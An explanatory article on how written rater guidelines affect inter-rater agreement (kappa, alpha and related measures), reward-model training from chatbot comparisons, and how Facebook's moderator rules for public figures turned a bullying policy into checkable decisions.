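# How rater guidelines shape agreement, policy consistency and embedded values in annotation

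## Raters, guidelines and how agreement is measured

Data annotation means attaching labels to text, images or other material so that researchers can study it or train a computer model on it. Some labels sort single items, as when a person marks a social media post as hateful or not. Others record a comparison, as when a person picks the better of two chatbot answers. Companies and research groups pay for thousands of these judgments and use them to build the filters that remove posts and the scoring models that shape how a chatbot answers. The people who make the judgments are called raters, as are the AI models that now do part of the same job.

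Most projects give raters written guidelines along with the question. These contain the definitions, rules, priorities and examples that raters have to apply, and can be as short as one sentence or as long as a book. Projects use them because people mean different things by "hateful" and by "better", and a model trained on a mixture of those meanings will apply none of them consistently.

### A labeling task and a comparison task

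Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, paid British crowd workers to label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful. Some raters were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told to ignore what other people might think. Others were asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", given a link to detailed criteria, and told to ignore their own feelings. The posts and labels were the same, but the first task was closer to answering a survey and the second was closer to applying a statute.

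*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is a good public example of the comparison task. It collected judgments on more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. A rater sees a conversation and two candidate replies to its last message, written by different models. The rater chooses one of six verdicts, ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with "slightly better" for either response in the middle and no option for a tie. The rater can also declare both replies invalid, and writes a sentence or two of justification. Three to five raters judge each pair independently. They may search the internet to check facts but may not ask a language model for help. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience in software for the code.

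### What a guideline document contains

The core of rater guidelines is a set of definitions. One group of raters in the Twitter study had only a short definition, which counts a post as hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or members of the group for belonging to it. This excludes an abusive post about a rival football club, however nasty, but doesn't settle whether an insult to a religious festival is an insult to the believers. The rater has to decide. This room for personal judgment where the rules conflict or are silent is called the rater's discretion. Longer guidelines reduce it, but Röttger and colleagues doubt that any guidelines can remove it, since even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation.

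The NVIDIA guidelines define five qualities of an answer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, length and complexity of language) and describe every point on a five-point scale for each. They also give decision rules for turning observations into scores. For example, when a user writes in Chinese, the rater takes two points off for coherence if the chatbot replies in English and four if it replies in Japanese. When the qualities conflict, raters should put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, and consider length and complexity only when everything else is equal. If there is still a tie, they should slightly prefer the shorter answer.

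Worked examples show raters how to apply the rules. In one, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first reply correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the second wrongly names England but gets the date and city right. Wang and colleagues instruct raters to prefer the first because it correctly answers what the user asked, and two small errors matter less than one large one. In *REPA* (2025), which covers chatbots answering in Russian, raters compare two answers on each of several types of error, and an answer fails on a type whether it contains one error of that type or several. Under that rule, a rater asked about factual errors would have to mark both football answers as bad. Neither rule is a mistake, but the two projects would label the same pair differently even if their raters had the same opinion of the answers.

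Finally, guidelines need escalation rules for items that a rater should not settle alone. NVIDIA's raters flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, copyrighted text, or unsafe content. They do this whatever the user's apparent motive, even if a novelist wants bomb ingredients for an escape scene. Other projects send disputed items to an expert for a final decision, a step called adjudication.

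Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots from human judgments, that the buyer of the data and the firm that supplies the raters agree on such instructions before work begins. The first weeks of a contract are then largely for calibration, and buyers should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches. The written document is therefore only part of what a rater learns. Wang and colleagues found that raters managed by one supplier mostly gave firm verdicts, while those managed by another, who judged the non-English conversations, clustered around "slightly better". The first supplier may have trained its raters to give firm verdicts, or the non-English questions may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers, but the data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

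### How comparisons become a reward model

Developers can train a filter directly on labeled posts. Comparisons need an extra step, because "A is better than B" doesn't give a score for a new answer. The usual solution is to train a reward model on the raters' comparisons. A reward model is a language model with a small layer added so that it reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers then have a chatbot write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

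The link between scores and comparisons is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same question. The probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Lambert's derivation assumes that each answer has a positive strength and that its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Defining the score as the logarithm of the strength gives the formula above.

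Training goes through the comparisons one by one. For each, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is about 0.13 if that answer scored 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scored 2 points lower. In the second case, the adjustment that follows moves the two scores towards the rater's order.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question changes none of the predicted preferences. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute amount of quality. An answer can win even if it is incorrect, because it only has to be less bad than the one it is compared with.

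The formula can also give the same result for different kinds of disagreement. Suppose ten raters compare the same two answers and split six to four. The best-fitting scores lie about 0.4 apart whether all ten found the answers nearly equal and chose more or less at random, or six firmly wanted one kind of answer and four firmly wanted the other.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Before training a model on labels, teams normally check whether independent raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the raters match. But raters can match by chance, and often will if one label is much more common than the other.

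Take two raters who each read the same 100 posts. Each flags 20 as hateful, and 10 of the flagged posts are the same.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater 1 passes | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 posts, so observed agreement is 80%. Now imagine that each had flagged a fifth of the posts at random. Both would flag the same post 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both would pass it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance alone would give them 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses how far the raters got beyond that point, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

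kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

So 80% agreement can correspond to a kappa that most people would call mediocre. The gap between agreement and kappa grows as one label becomes rarer. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a veterinary example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each animal was fit for breeding, and they agreed on 53, or 88%. Because they passed nearly every dog, chance agreement was 86% and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the examiners still agreed on 53 dogs but failed about as many of them as they passed, chance agreement fell to 50% and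 kappa rose to 0.77.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In the dog data, the low kappa reflects real disagreement. Of the eight dogs that at least one examiner failed, both failed only one, so they hardly agreed on the decision that mattered, despite 88% agreement overall. Kowalska and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting agreement on each label separately alongside kappa. For the 100 posts above, agreement is 87.5% on passing and 50% on flagging. The paradox is common in this work because hateful posts are rare in most samples of ordinary traffic. It also means that kappas from two datasets with different shares of hateful posts are not directly comparable.

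Cohen's formula handles exactly two raters. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among agreement measures, describes the alternatives for three or more. Fleiss' kappa applies when three or more raters label every item and each item has the same number of labels. It measures agreement as the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters flag a post and the third passes it, one of the three pairs agrees. It estimates chance agreement from the overall share of each label. The paradox also affects Fleiss' kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that it affects all kappa-type measures.

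Krippendorff's alpha is the more flexible choice. It works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing labels, so it suits large projects in which no rater sees everything. On a graded scale, it can also count two ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two at opposite ends. For the 100 posts, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Content analysts commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, but these thresholds are conventions, and researchers dispute whether they suit subjective tasks.

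Cohen's kappa also has a weighted version for graded scales, and Wang and colleagues report a value of 0.89 with it. That is very high for a question as loosely defined as which answer is better. Part of the reason, as they acknowledge, is that they filtered the judgments first. For each pair of answers, they kept only the three verdicts closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if those three still lay far apart. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judgments it includes.

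### Reliability and validity

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, which means that repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Validity means that the measurements capture what they are meant to. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Guidelines can also produce labels that are reliable but not valid. Suppose a company tells its raters to flag only posts that contain a word from a fixed list of slurs. Kappa would be close to 1, but because the rule tests only vocabulary, the raters would flag people quoting a slur to condemn it and pass a polite post arguing that some minority should lose the right to vote. James argues more generally that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. Reliability does not guarantee validity,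 but it still matters, because labels that change with the rater cannot track anything else very closely.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether disagreement is a defect depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one belief set out in the guidelines and put their own aside. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own judgment, and the differences between them count as data. The question about the criteria for hate speech is prescriptive, while the question about what the rater personally feels is descriptive.

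Prescriptive labels suit a social media company that removes posts under a published policy. The company needs a filter that treats the same post the same way every time, and raters who flag posts by personal taste don't help with that. Low agreement in this setting is a reason to act, because either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. Detailed criteria seem to help, as agreement in the Twitter study was far higher with them than without them.

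Descriptive labels suit researchers who want to know how views of hateful or toxic speech vary. Earlier surveys found, for example, that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. Strict guidelines would have removed this difference. However, a fair picture of a population's views on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, and a stray click looks just like a sincere minority opinion. With descriptive labels, kappa at best measures how subjective the task is, and is little help in judging whether the raters did it well.

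Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving it undecided whether raters should apply a single policy or give their own opinions. A project that does this and hands out a vague definition gets labels that represent neither. The warning does not apply to projects that combine the two aims deliberately, as *REPA* does. Its raters first go through the types of error under fixed rules, then say which answer they liked better overall, where there are no rules and they are explicitly invited to rely on their own preferences. If two raters disagree about an error, one of them has probably made a mistake or the definition is loose, but both can be right when they disagree about which answer is better overall.

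## Do written definitions and detailed instructions raise agreement?

The experiments suggest that instructions raise agreement when they settle cases that raters would otherwise decide for themselves. Many instructions, including some long ones, don't do this, so the higher agreement with detailed criteria in the Twitter study doesn't show that writing more always raises agreement.

### A definition on its own

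Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested a definition on its own. To begin building a collection of German tweets about the European refugee crisis, six researchers on the team labeled 541 tweets, with two researchers labeling each tweet. All six knew the published definitions of hate speech, yet their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.38.

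They then recruited 56 people and randomly assigned each to one of two online surveys about the same 20 tweets. Twenty-five people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The rule prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. The other 31 saw no definition and relied on their own opinion. Everyone answered three questions about each tweet: whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

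Agreement was very low in both groups. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three questions and was not consistently higher with the definition. But the definition did change people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets on average, against 17.6% for those who did not. They also gave the same answer to the hate speech question and the ban question in all but 18 of 500 cases. People without the definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban fewer than half that many.

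Ross and colleagues conclude that raters partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. That seems right, but the definition was a rule about what Twitter bans, so anyone who decided that a tweet met it had largely answered the question about banning the tweet too. The definition shifted the group's average answer but did not increase agreement among its members. It also had little effect on which tweets were judged worst, as the share of people calling a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. With only 20 tweets and 56 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in agreement, but neither group came close to the conventional threshold of 0.8.

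### Detailed criteria for the same posts

Röttger and colleagues directly compared a short definition with detailed criteria. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and all the groups labeled the same 200 posts in the same order.

| What the raters had | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
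| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters with the short definition agreed no more than raters who gave their personal opinion. The two groups also disagreed about largely the same posts, which suggests that people with the short definition were mostly still applying their own views. With the detailed criteria, disagreement between pairs of raters fell from more than a quarter of judgments to about 6%. Kappa rose because raters matched more often, not because of how it treats rare labels, since the published figures imply chance agreement between 67% and 71% in all three groups.

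The researchers designed the experiment to produce disagreement. From an older collection, they used only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. They also put ten men and ten women in each group, expecting the sexes to differ about hateful content. This makes the 0.78 more impressive, because the criteria raised agreement on posts that people were known to read differently. But the gap between the groups would probably be smaller for ordinary posts, since raters can agree very closely on clearly hateful or clearly harmless posts even with minimal guidelines.

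A kappa of 0.78 from one set of 200 short English posts, with British raters and only two possible labels, is weak evidence about a task with nine categories or a six-point scale. The experiment also did not test whether the labels were better. The prompts in the paper's appendix show that only the raters with detailed criteria were asked to disregard their feelings. This may have helped, but it is unlikely to account for much of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78.

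### What detailed rules settle

The short definition requires raters to judge both whether a text is abusive and whether its target is protected. Two raters who accept the definition can still label a sneering joke differently, because one thinks it is abusive and the other thinks it is merely rude. A rule for labeling sneering jokes removes that disagreement in labels, whether or not the raters agree with the rule.

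Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, set out five decisions for anyone writing a definition of hate speech. Drawing on law and social science, they ask:

- which groups count as targets
- whether hostility towards a socially dominant group counts
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what in the text must connect the abuse to the group
- how serious the potential consequences must be

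The scheme is modular, so a project can set each criterion to suit its purpose. The criteria for a platform meant to be pleasant might cover insults, while those for a system that supports law enforcement might cover only what is punishable. A project studying opinions can leave a criterion open.

Examples from Khurana and colleagues show how much a short definition leaves undecided. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but addressing it to a member of a minority does not by itself make it hate speech under their criteria. Adding a slur for that minority does, because the slur ties the threat to the group. A project that takes the speaker into account may exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group. The hashtag #BanIslam is harder to classify. Dutch law protects believers but leaves ample room for attacks on a religion, so a rater following that distinction might allow the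 hashtag, while Khurana and colleagues think it can clearly harm Muslims.

Khurana and colleagues also checked the definitions behind 20 English datasets. Eighteen named the possible target groups, but only four explicitly limited hate speech to non-dominant groups, and none mentioned the speaker's characteristics. They did not test whether raters agree more when a project fills these gaps. Some posts would stay difficult even then. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, and a rule that covers incitement to violence leaves raters to decide how severe the violence has to be. A few worked examples of posts that do and don't qualify would probably help more than extra wording in the definition.

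### Longer instructions that settle nothing new

If detailed guidelines raise agreement by telling raters how to decide particular cases, extra text that doesn't do this should have little effect. An experiment by Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, comes close to testing this. In it, 354 Americans each rated six news articles for four kinds of bias, on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, a rater received one of three definitions at random, in either a short or a long version. The long versions added explanation and examples of the same idea, but no rules for borderline cases.

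Length made almost no difference. Alpha was 0.40 with the long versions and 0.35 with the short ones, both within the margin of error for the whole experiment. Average ratings differed by length for only one of the four kinds of bias, and only slightly (3.50 against 3.24). Raters found the short and long versions equally clear.

For bias in language, raters given a definition about slanted word choice gave an average rating of 3.77, while those given one about demeaning labels gave 2.97 on the same articles, so the raters had not simply ignored the definitions. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people quickly form a working idea of what they are looking for and fit any further explanation into it. The null result is limited because every question began "In my opinion", which invites personal judgment, and because only 15% of the combinations of article and definition had more than one rater,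 which makes the estimates of agreement rough.

A study of medical images fits the explanation less well. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 raters mark surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Raters received minimal written instructions, extended text, or extended text with pictures. The extended text included counterexamples and advice on unusual cases, as detailed guidelines are supposed to, but it brought no significant improvement over the minimal version.

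Pictures did help. Compared with minimal text, the odds of a severe error, meaning a marking that entirely missed the instrument in the reference, fell by 63%. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. The study measured accuracy against expert reference markings, so it doesn't directly show whether pictures raise agreement between raters. It does suggest that a written rule for an unusual case is of limited use if raters can't recognize the case, and that a picture helps them recognize it when more text may not.

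The choice of raters mattered even more. With the same instructions, raters from professional labeling companies had less than a tenth of crowd workers' odds of making a severe error. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Wu and Quinn, which found that concrete examples improve accuracy specifically when raters lack knowledge of the task. But in the surgical images, adding pictures to the extended text cut severe errors by about 34% at the typical professional company and by only 14% among the crowd workers. Perhaps the professionals took more care with the instructions, since labeling was more often their main source of income.

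In a survey by Rädsch and colleagues, 298 professional raters named poor instructions as the leading cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating and poor images. They also expected fuller text to help. Poor instructions probably do cause problems, but the experiment gives little evidence that longer ones solve them.

### Training and discussion

Calibration usually means that raters label a small batch and discuss their disagreements, and the researchers revise the guidelines before the next batch. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) reports a typical case, in which two raters sorted the messages of people seeking emotional support into nine categories. Over four rounds of ten dialogues each, kappa was 0.496, 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667. The fall in the second round came after the researchers introduced a simplified procedure. On the full collection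 of 200 dialogues, kappa was 0.639, so most of the gain lasted. However, the raters were by then also seeing suggestions from a software system, which may have raised their agreement.

It is hard to tell from such figures whether the guidelines had improved or the two raters had got used to each other. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) offers some evidence that familiarity between raters matters. Three experienced raters agreed on whether stigma was present in 62% of items. When a new rater joined for the next round, agreement fell to 39%. The new rater saw stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning raters saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

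The newcomer's disagreement suggests that the guidelines left out some of what the experienced raters had worked out between them. With only one newcomer, it is also possible that this person was careless or had an unusually low threshold. Dropping the newcomer would have restored the agreement score without improving the guidelines. To find out how much of its agreement comes from the written guidelines, a team could give them to several new raters and see how well the new raters agree with the experienced ones.

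Practice alone seems to do little to raise agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 raters (psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents) who looked for 20 social influence techniques in dialogues aimed at adolescents. After training in the definitions, each rater labeled 30 dialogues, attended a question session, and labeled about 175 more over two weeks. They then relabeled the original 30 from scratch.

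Alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, not a significant change. The raters got faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and felt more competent and confident. The organizers had deliberately kept examples out of the question session to avoid influencing particular judgments. This was reasonable, since they wanted to watch the raters' judgments develop on their own, but it left out the part of training that settles how to rate particular cases. Each dialogue also had one rater from each of the five groups, who could be expected to notice different things in it.

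### Labeling the same items again

Several projects report higher agreement after raters go over the same items a second time, but the meaning of that increase depends heavily on what happened between the two rounds. In an extreme case from *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, twelve trainee raters labeled 34 remarks, saw the reference labels, and revised their answers. Their average kappa with the reference rose from 0.494 to 0.884. *DeliChess* rightly warns that the second figure shows how trainees responded to seeing the answers and does not measure independent agreement.

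In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two raters independently judged 120 conversations in which an AI agent dealt with customers of an airline or a shop. They agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had followed company policy. The raters then met once to discuss the criteria and made a new rule to judge the situation at the end of the conversation, so that an agent that corrected its own mistake counted as compliant. Both then independently answered the policy question again for all 120 conversations.

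Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306, another case of the kappa paradox. After the change, both raters answered "yes" for most conversations, and the published figures imply that chance agreement rose from 49% to 63%, which cancelled the gain. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa whose estimate of chance agreement falls when one label dominates, rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

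The meeting looks successful judged by AC1 alone but useless judged by kappa alone, so Im's decision in advance to report both was a good precaution. The new rule probably resolved disagreements over conversations in which an agent corrected itself. But the figures imply that in the second round the raters agreed on a policy violation in only about 13 conversations and disagreed on 31, so they were still far from a shared idea of what a violation was.

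*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) found a much larger rise in agreement without any new rules. Three raters scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). Agreement, measured as the correlation between pairs of raters, ranged from 0.525 to 0.627, where 1 means two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

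Four months later, two of the three raters scored 250 of the texts again. In 220 of these, one rater's original score had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. The other 30 had little or moderate disagreement and were included for comparison. The researchers told the raters that they wanted to see how scores might differ after four months, but did not mention that most of the texts had divided the raters. They report no discussion of the disputed texts and no revision of the definitions between the rounds. The correlation between the two raters on these 250 texts rose to 0.678. The first-round correlation was 0.148 according to the paper's table and 0.237 according to its text.

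Much of this rise probably comes from how the researchers chose the texts. A collection of extreme disagreements will include many texts that one rater misread or scored in an unusual mood. Most of these accidents don't happen again when the text is rescored, so the scores move closer together even if nobody has learned anything, an effect called regression to the mean. The same two raters' scores had correlated at 0.627 across all 1,000 texts, so the second round only brought the disputed texts back to about that level.

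Other results point to unstable scores. The raters' new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.579) than with their own earlier scores (0.419). One rater said that after several subjective texts in a row, they had perhaps begun looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower. Gailit and colleagues had shown each rater the texts in a different random order, so this effect would have pushed the raters' scores apart. To find out whether a second look helps, a project would need to repeat a random sample of texts rather than the most disputed ones.

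### Task layout, time and fatigue

Agreement can also change when a project divides the judgment into smaller parts. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' medical questions, with three physicians per answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, using detailed written instructions for both tasks. Rating by sentence raised kappa for correctness from 0.74 to about 0.90 but lowered it for relevance from 0.71 to about 0.30.

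Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual statement on its own, while the relevance of a sentence depends on the rest of the answer. This is plausible, but their version of kappa assumes that raters choosing at random would pick each label equally often. It therefore gives high values when almost every sentence is plainly correct, which may explain part of the rise.

The sentence ratings also took longer, averaging 460 seconds per answer compared with 239 for a rating of the whole answer, and the physicians found them more demanding. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results with about half the effort. For relevance, the sentence ratings produced less agreement, so there was no reason to use them.

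Screen layout can change the labels even when raters read identical written instructions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 raters label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The title refers to the effect of collection methods on labels and on the models trained with them. All the raters read the same definitions and examples, but each used one of five layouts. One put both labels on a single screen. Others put the two questions on separate screens for each tweet, or had raters answer one question for a batch of up to 50 tweets before starting the other.

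Raters using the single screen marked 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5% when raters answered the hate speech question for the whole batch first. The share marked as offensive language was also lowest with the single screen, at 51.6%, and reached 59.0% with another layout. Models trained on the single-screen labels were slightly worse at recognizing offensive language. Two teams can therefore use the same guidelines and still get noticeably different data if they lay out the task differently. The study did not compare agreement within each layout, so it does not show which layout makes raters agree most.

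Kern and colleagues suspect that fatigue lowered the quality of the second batch in layouts that had two. Raters in the media bias experiment spent 176 seconds reading the first article and 104 reading the sixth, which is also consistent with fatigue. But their ratings did not drift up or down over the session, so they may just have become quicker at the task. Those raters read six articles with a fairly short definition of each kind of bias. The Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long, and none of these experiments shows how well people apply a document of that length after hours of work.

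## How guidelines enforce a content policy

Moderator guidelines grow to hundreds of pages largely because a published policy is too general to determine what happens to each post. Facebook's bullying policy, for example, lets people criticize public figures more harshly than private individuals, but leaves moderators to decide whether a reporter on a local newspaper is a public figure. These moderators are raters whose labels take effect directly, since Facebook removes posts they mark as violating the policy.

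### From a policy sentence to a decision

In October 2020, five months before the 300-page guidelines leaked, the company reviewed how it separated public figures from everyone else. The slides for that meeting, Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), list the tests then in use. A person was a public figure if any one of these applied:

- they held a government position through a political process
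- they were running for office, or had lost an election in the past 30 days
- they had at least 100,000 fans or followers on one social media account
- a broadcaster or news publication employed them to write or speak publicly
- at least five news articles in the past two years had mentioned them in the title, subtitle or preview

The definition replaced a judgment about someone's place in public life with facts that a moderator could look up. The guidelines then sorted attacks by severity and protected each group of people from some kinds but not others. Moderators had to remove calls for suicide whoever the target was. They had to remove comparisons to animals if the target was a private individual, but left them up if the target was an adult public figure. They removed calls for the death of an adult public figure only if the user had tagged or mentioned that person, which Facebook called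 purposeful exposure. A post wishing a senator dead could therefore stay up if it didn't tag her and broke no other policy, such as the one on threats. Minors and people who had become famous against their will got more protection.

If a user had compared a newspaper reporter to a rat in 2020, a moderator would have found that the reporter wrote for a news publication, classed her as a public figure, and left the post up. The moderator would not have considered how cruel the post was or whether the reporter had already endured months of abuse.

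The ban on comparing private individuals to animals still left moderators some discretion. It covered animals "culturally perceived as intellectually or physically inferior". Earlier versions of the policy, preserved on the *Bullying and Harassment* policy page of Meta, Facebook's parent company, give the cow and the monkey as examples, and the tiger and the lion as examples of animals outside the ban. Moderators still have to use their own judgment for animals that aren't listed, such as the fox.

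Worked examples reduce this discretion further. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) describes training materials in which Meta marked hypothetical posts "Allow" or "Remove" under a later change to its hate speech policy. A moderator who sees a similar post can copy the answer without working through the definition.

### Tests, audits and escalation

Written rules only produce consistent decisions if moderators know them. New raters therefore often take a qualification test, labeling posts the policy team has already decided, and start work only if they match those decisions often enough. Later spot checks test whether they still apply the rules correctly. Facebook audited its moderators every week in 2018, according to Quartz. But auditors are people applying the same guidelines, and Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) warn in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content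 Reviews* that disagreement among auditors is itself a source of error.

Moderators can also escalate an unclear post to a specialized team, which has more time and context, but only if they notice that the post is unclear. They also leave little record of their reasoning for others to check. In one case, Meta could not explain why two moderators had wrongly removed a post. It told the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, that it does not require moderators to document their reasons beyond classifying the post.

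### Revising the rule

According to the 2020 slides, the threshold of 100,000 followers had "no documented rationale", and the rule treated every journalist as a public figure, however obscure. The policy team recommended a higher threshold and a new category of limited scope public figures, meaning people known mainly for journalism or human rights activism, or famous through no choice of their own. The team tested the proposal on seven real people. The actress and activist Angelina Jolie remained a full public figure because her fame went beyond activism, while the journalist Anatoly Kurmanaev moved to the new category.

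Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) announced the change a year later, after consultations with a range of groups, including women's safety experts and satirists. As of late 2026, the published rule still follows that change.

| | October 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | At least 100,000 | More than 1 million |
| Officials | Any government position held through a political process | State and national level |
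| News coverage | Five articles in two years | "Substantial news coverage" |
| Journalists | All are public figures | Limited scope, if journalism is their main source of fame |

A post comparing an ordinary newspaper reporter to a rat is now removed, because the policy protects both private adults and limited scope public figures from such comparisons. Under the 2020 proposal, the policy team would decide case by case who belonged in the new category of limited scope public figures and put those people on a list. The revision therefore took a decision away from moderators, who only have to check the list.

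Smaller projects revise their guidelines in the same way during calibration. In *On the Definition of Prescriptive Annotation Guidelines for Language-Agnostic Subjectivity Detection*, Ruggeri, Antici and colleagues (2023) had six raters label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. The disagreements revealed four kinds of sentence that the guidelines didn't cover, and the team wrote a rule for each. For example, quotations now count as objective, however heated, because the task concerns only the views of the article's author.

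Average kappa rose from 0.39 in the first pilot round to 0.53 in the second. The second figure matches the result for the three raters who saw the sentences in random order. The other three read them in their original order, with context, and reached only 0.38. Ruggeri and colleagues concluded that raters should work without context. With so few raters, the difference could be chance, but if it is real, the project raised agreement partly by withholding information that a careful reader would want.

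### Why platforms need consistent decisions

The most obvious reason to enforce a policy consistently is to treat users equally. Suppose each moderator has a 60% chance of removing a borderline post. If two users publish the same post, the chance that one copy stays up and the other comes down is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%.

An appeal would not fix this, because appeals can correct mistakes only when there is a shared rule to check the first decision against. Without one, a second moderator from the same pool would reverse 40% of the removals, for reasons no better than the first moderator's.

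The same decisions often become training data. A model trained on identical posts labeled both ways can learn at best that moderators remove 60% of them. It will then remove all such posts or none, depending on where its engineers set the cut-off, so the engineers end up deciding a question of policy. An AI developer faces the same problem when raters disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse.

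### How consistent moderators are

There is little public evidence on how often content moderators disagree, given how much moderation takes place. *Venire* (2024), which presents a system for finding posts that moderators would disagree about, cites only two studies that tried to measure this directly, both on Reddit forums.

*BAN-PL* (2023) reports on the Polish site Wykop, where five trained moderators judge each reported post and the majority decides. In a test without the context they normally see, the moderators reached an average kappa of 0.59. This is well below the usual threshold of 0.8, though agreement might have been higher or lower with that context. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), raters judging Arabic posts reached a kappa of 0.522 when they applied Facebook's Community Standards and 0.366 when they gave their own opinion. The gain is much smaller than in the Twitter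 study described earlier, perhaps because the public standards are less detailed than the guidelines moderators use.

Companies report error rates rather than agreement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has people relabel a sample of removed posts, sometimes using two people and a third to break ties.

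This measure is useful but has two large gaps. It covers only removals and leaves out violating posts that stay up. It also uses Meta's own reading of its policy as the standard, so if the people checking the sample share a moderator's misunderstanding, they will record the mistake as a correct decision.

How small an error rate looks also depends on the choice of denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, but users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

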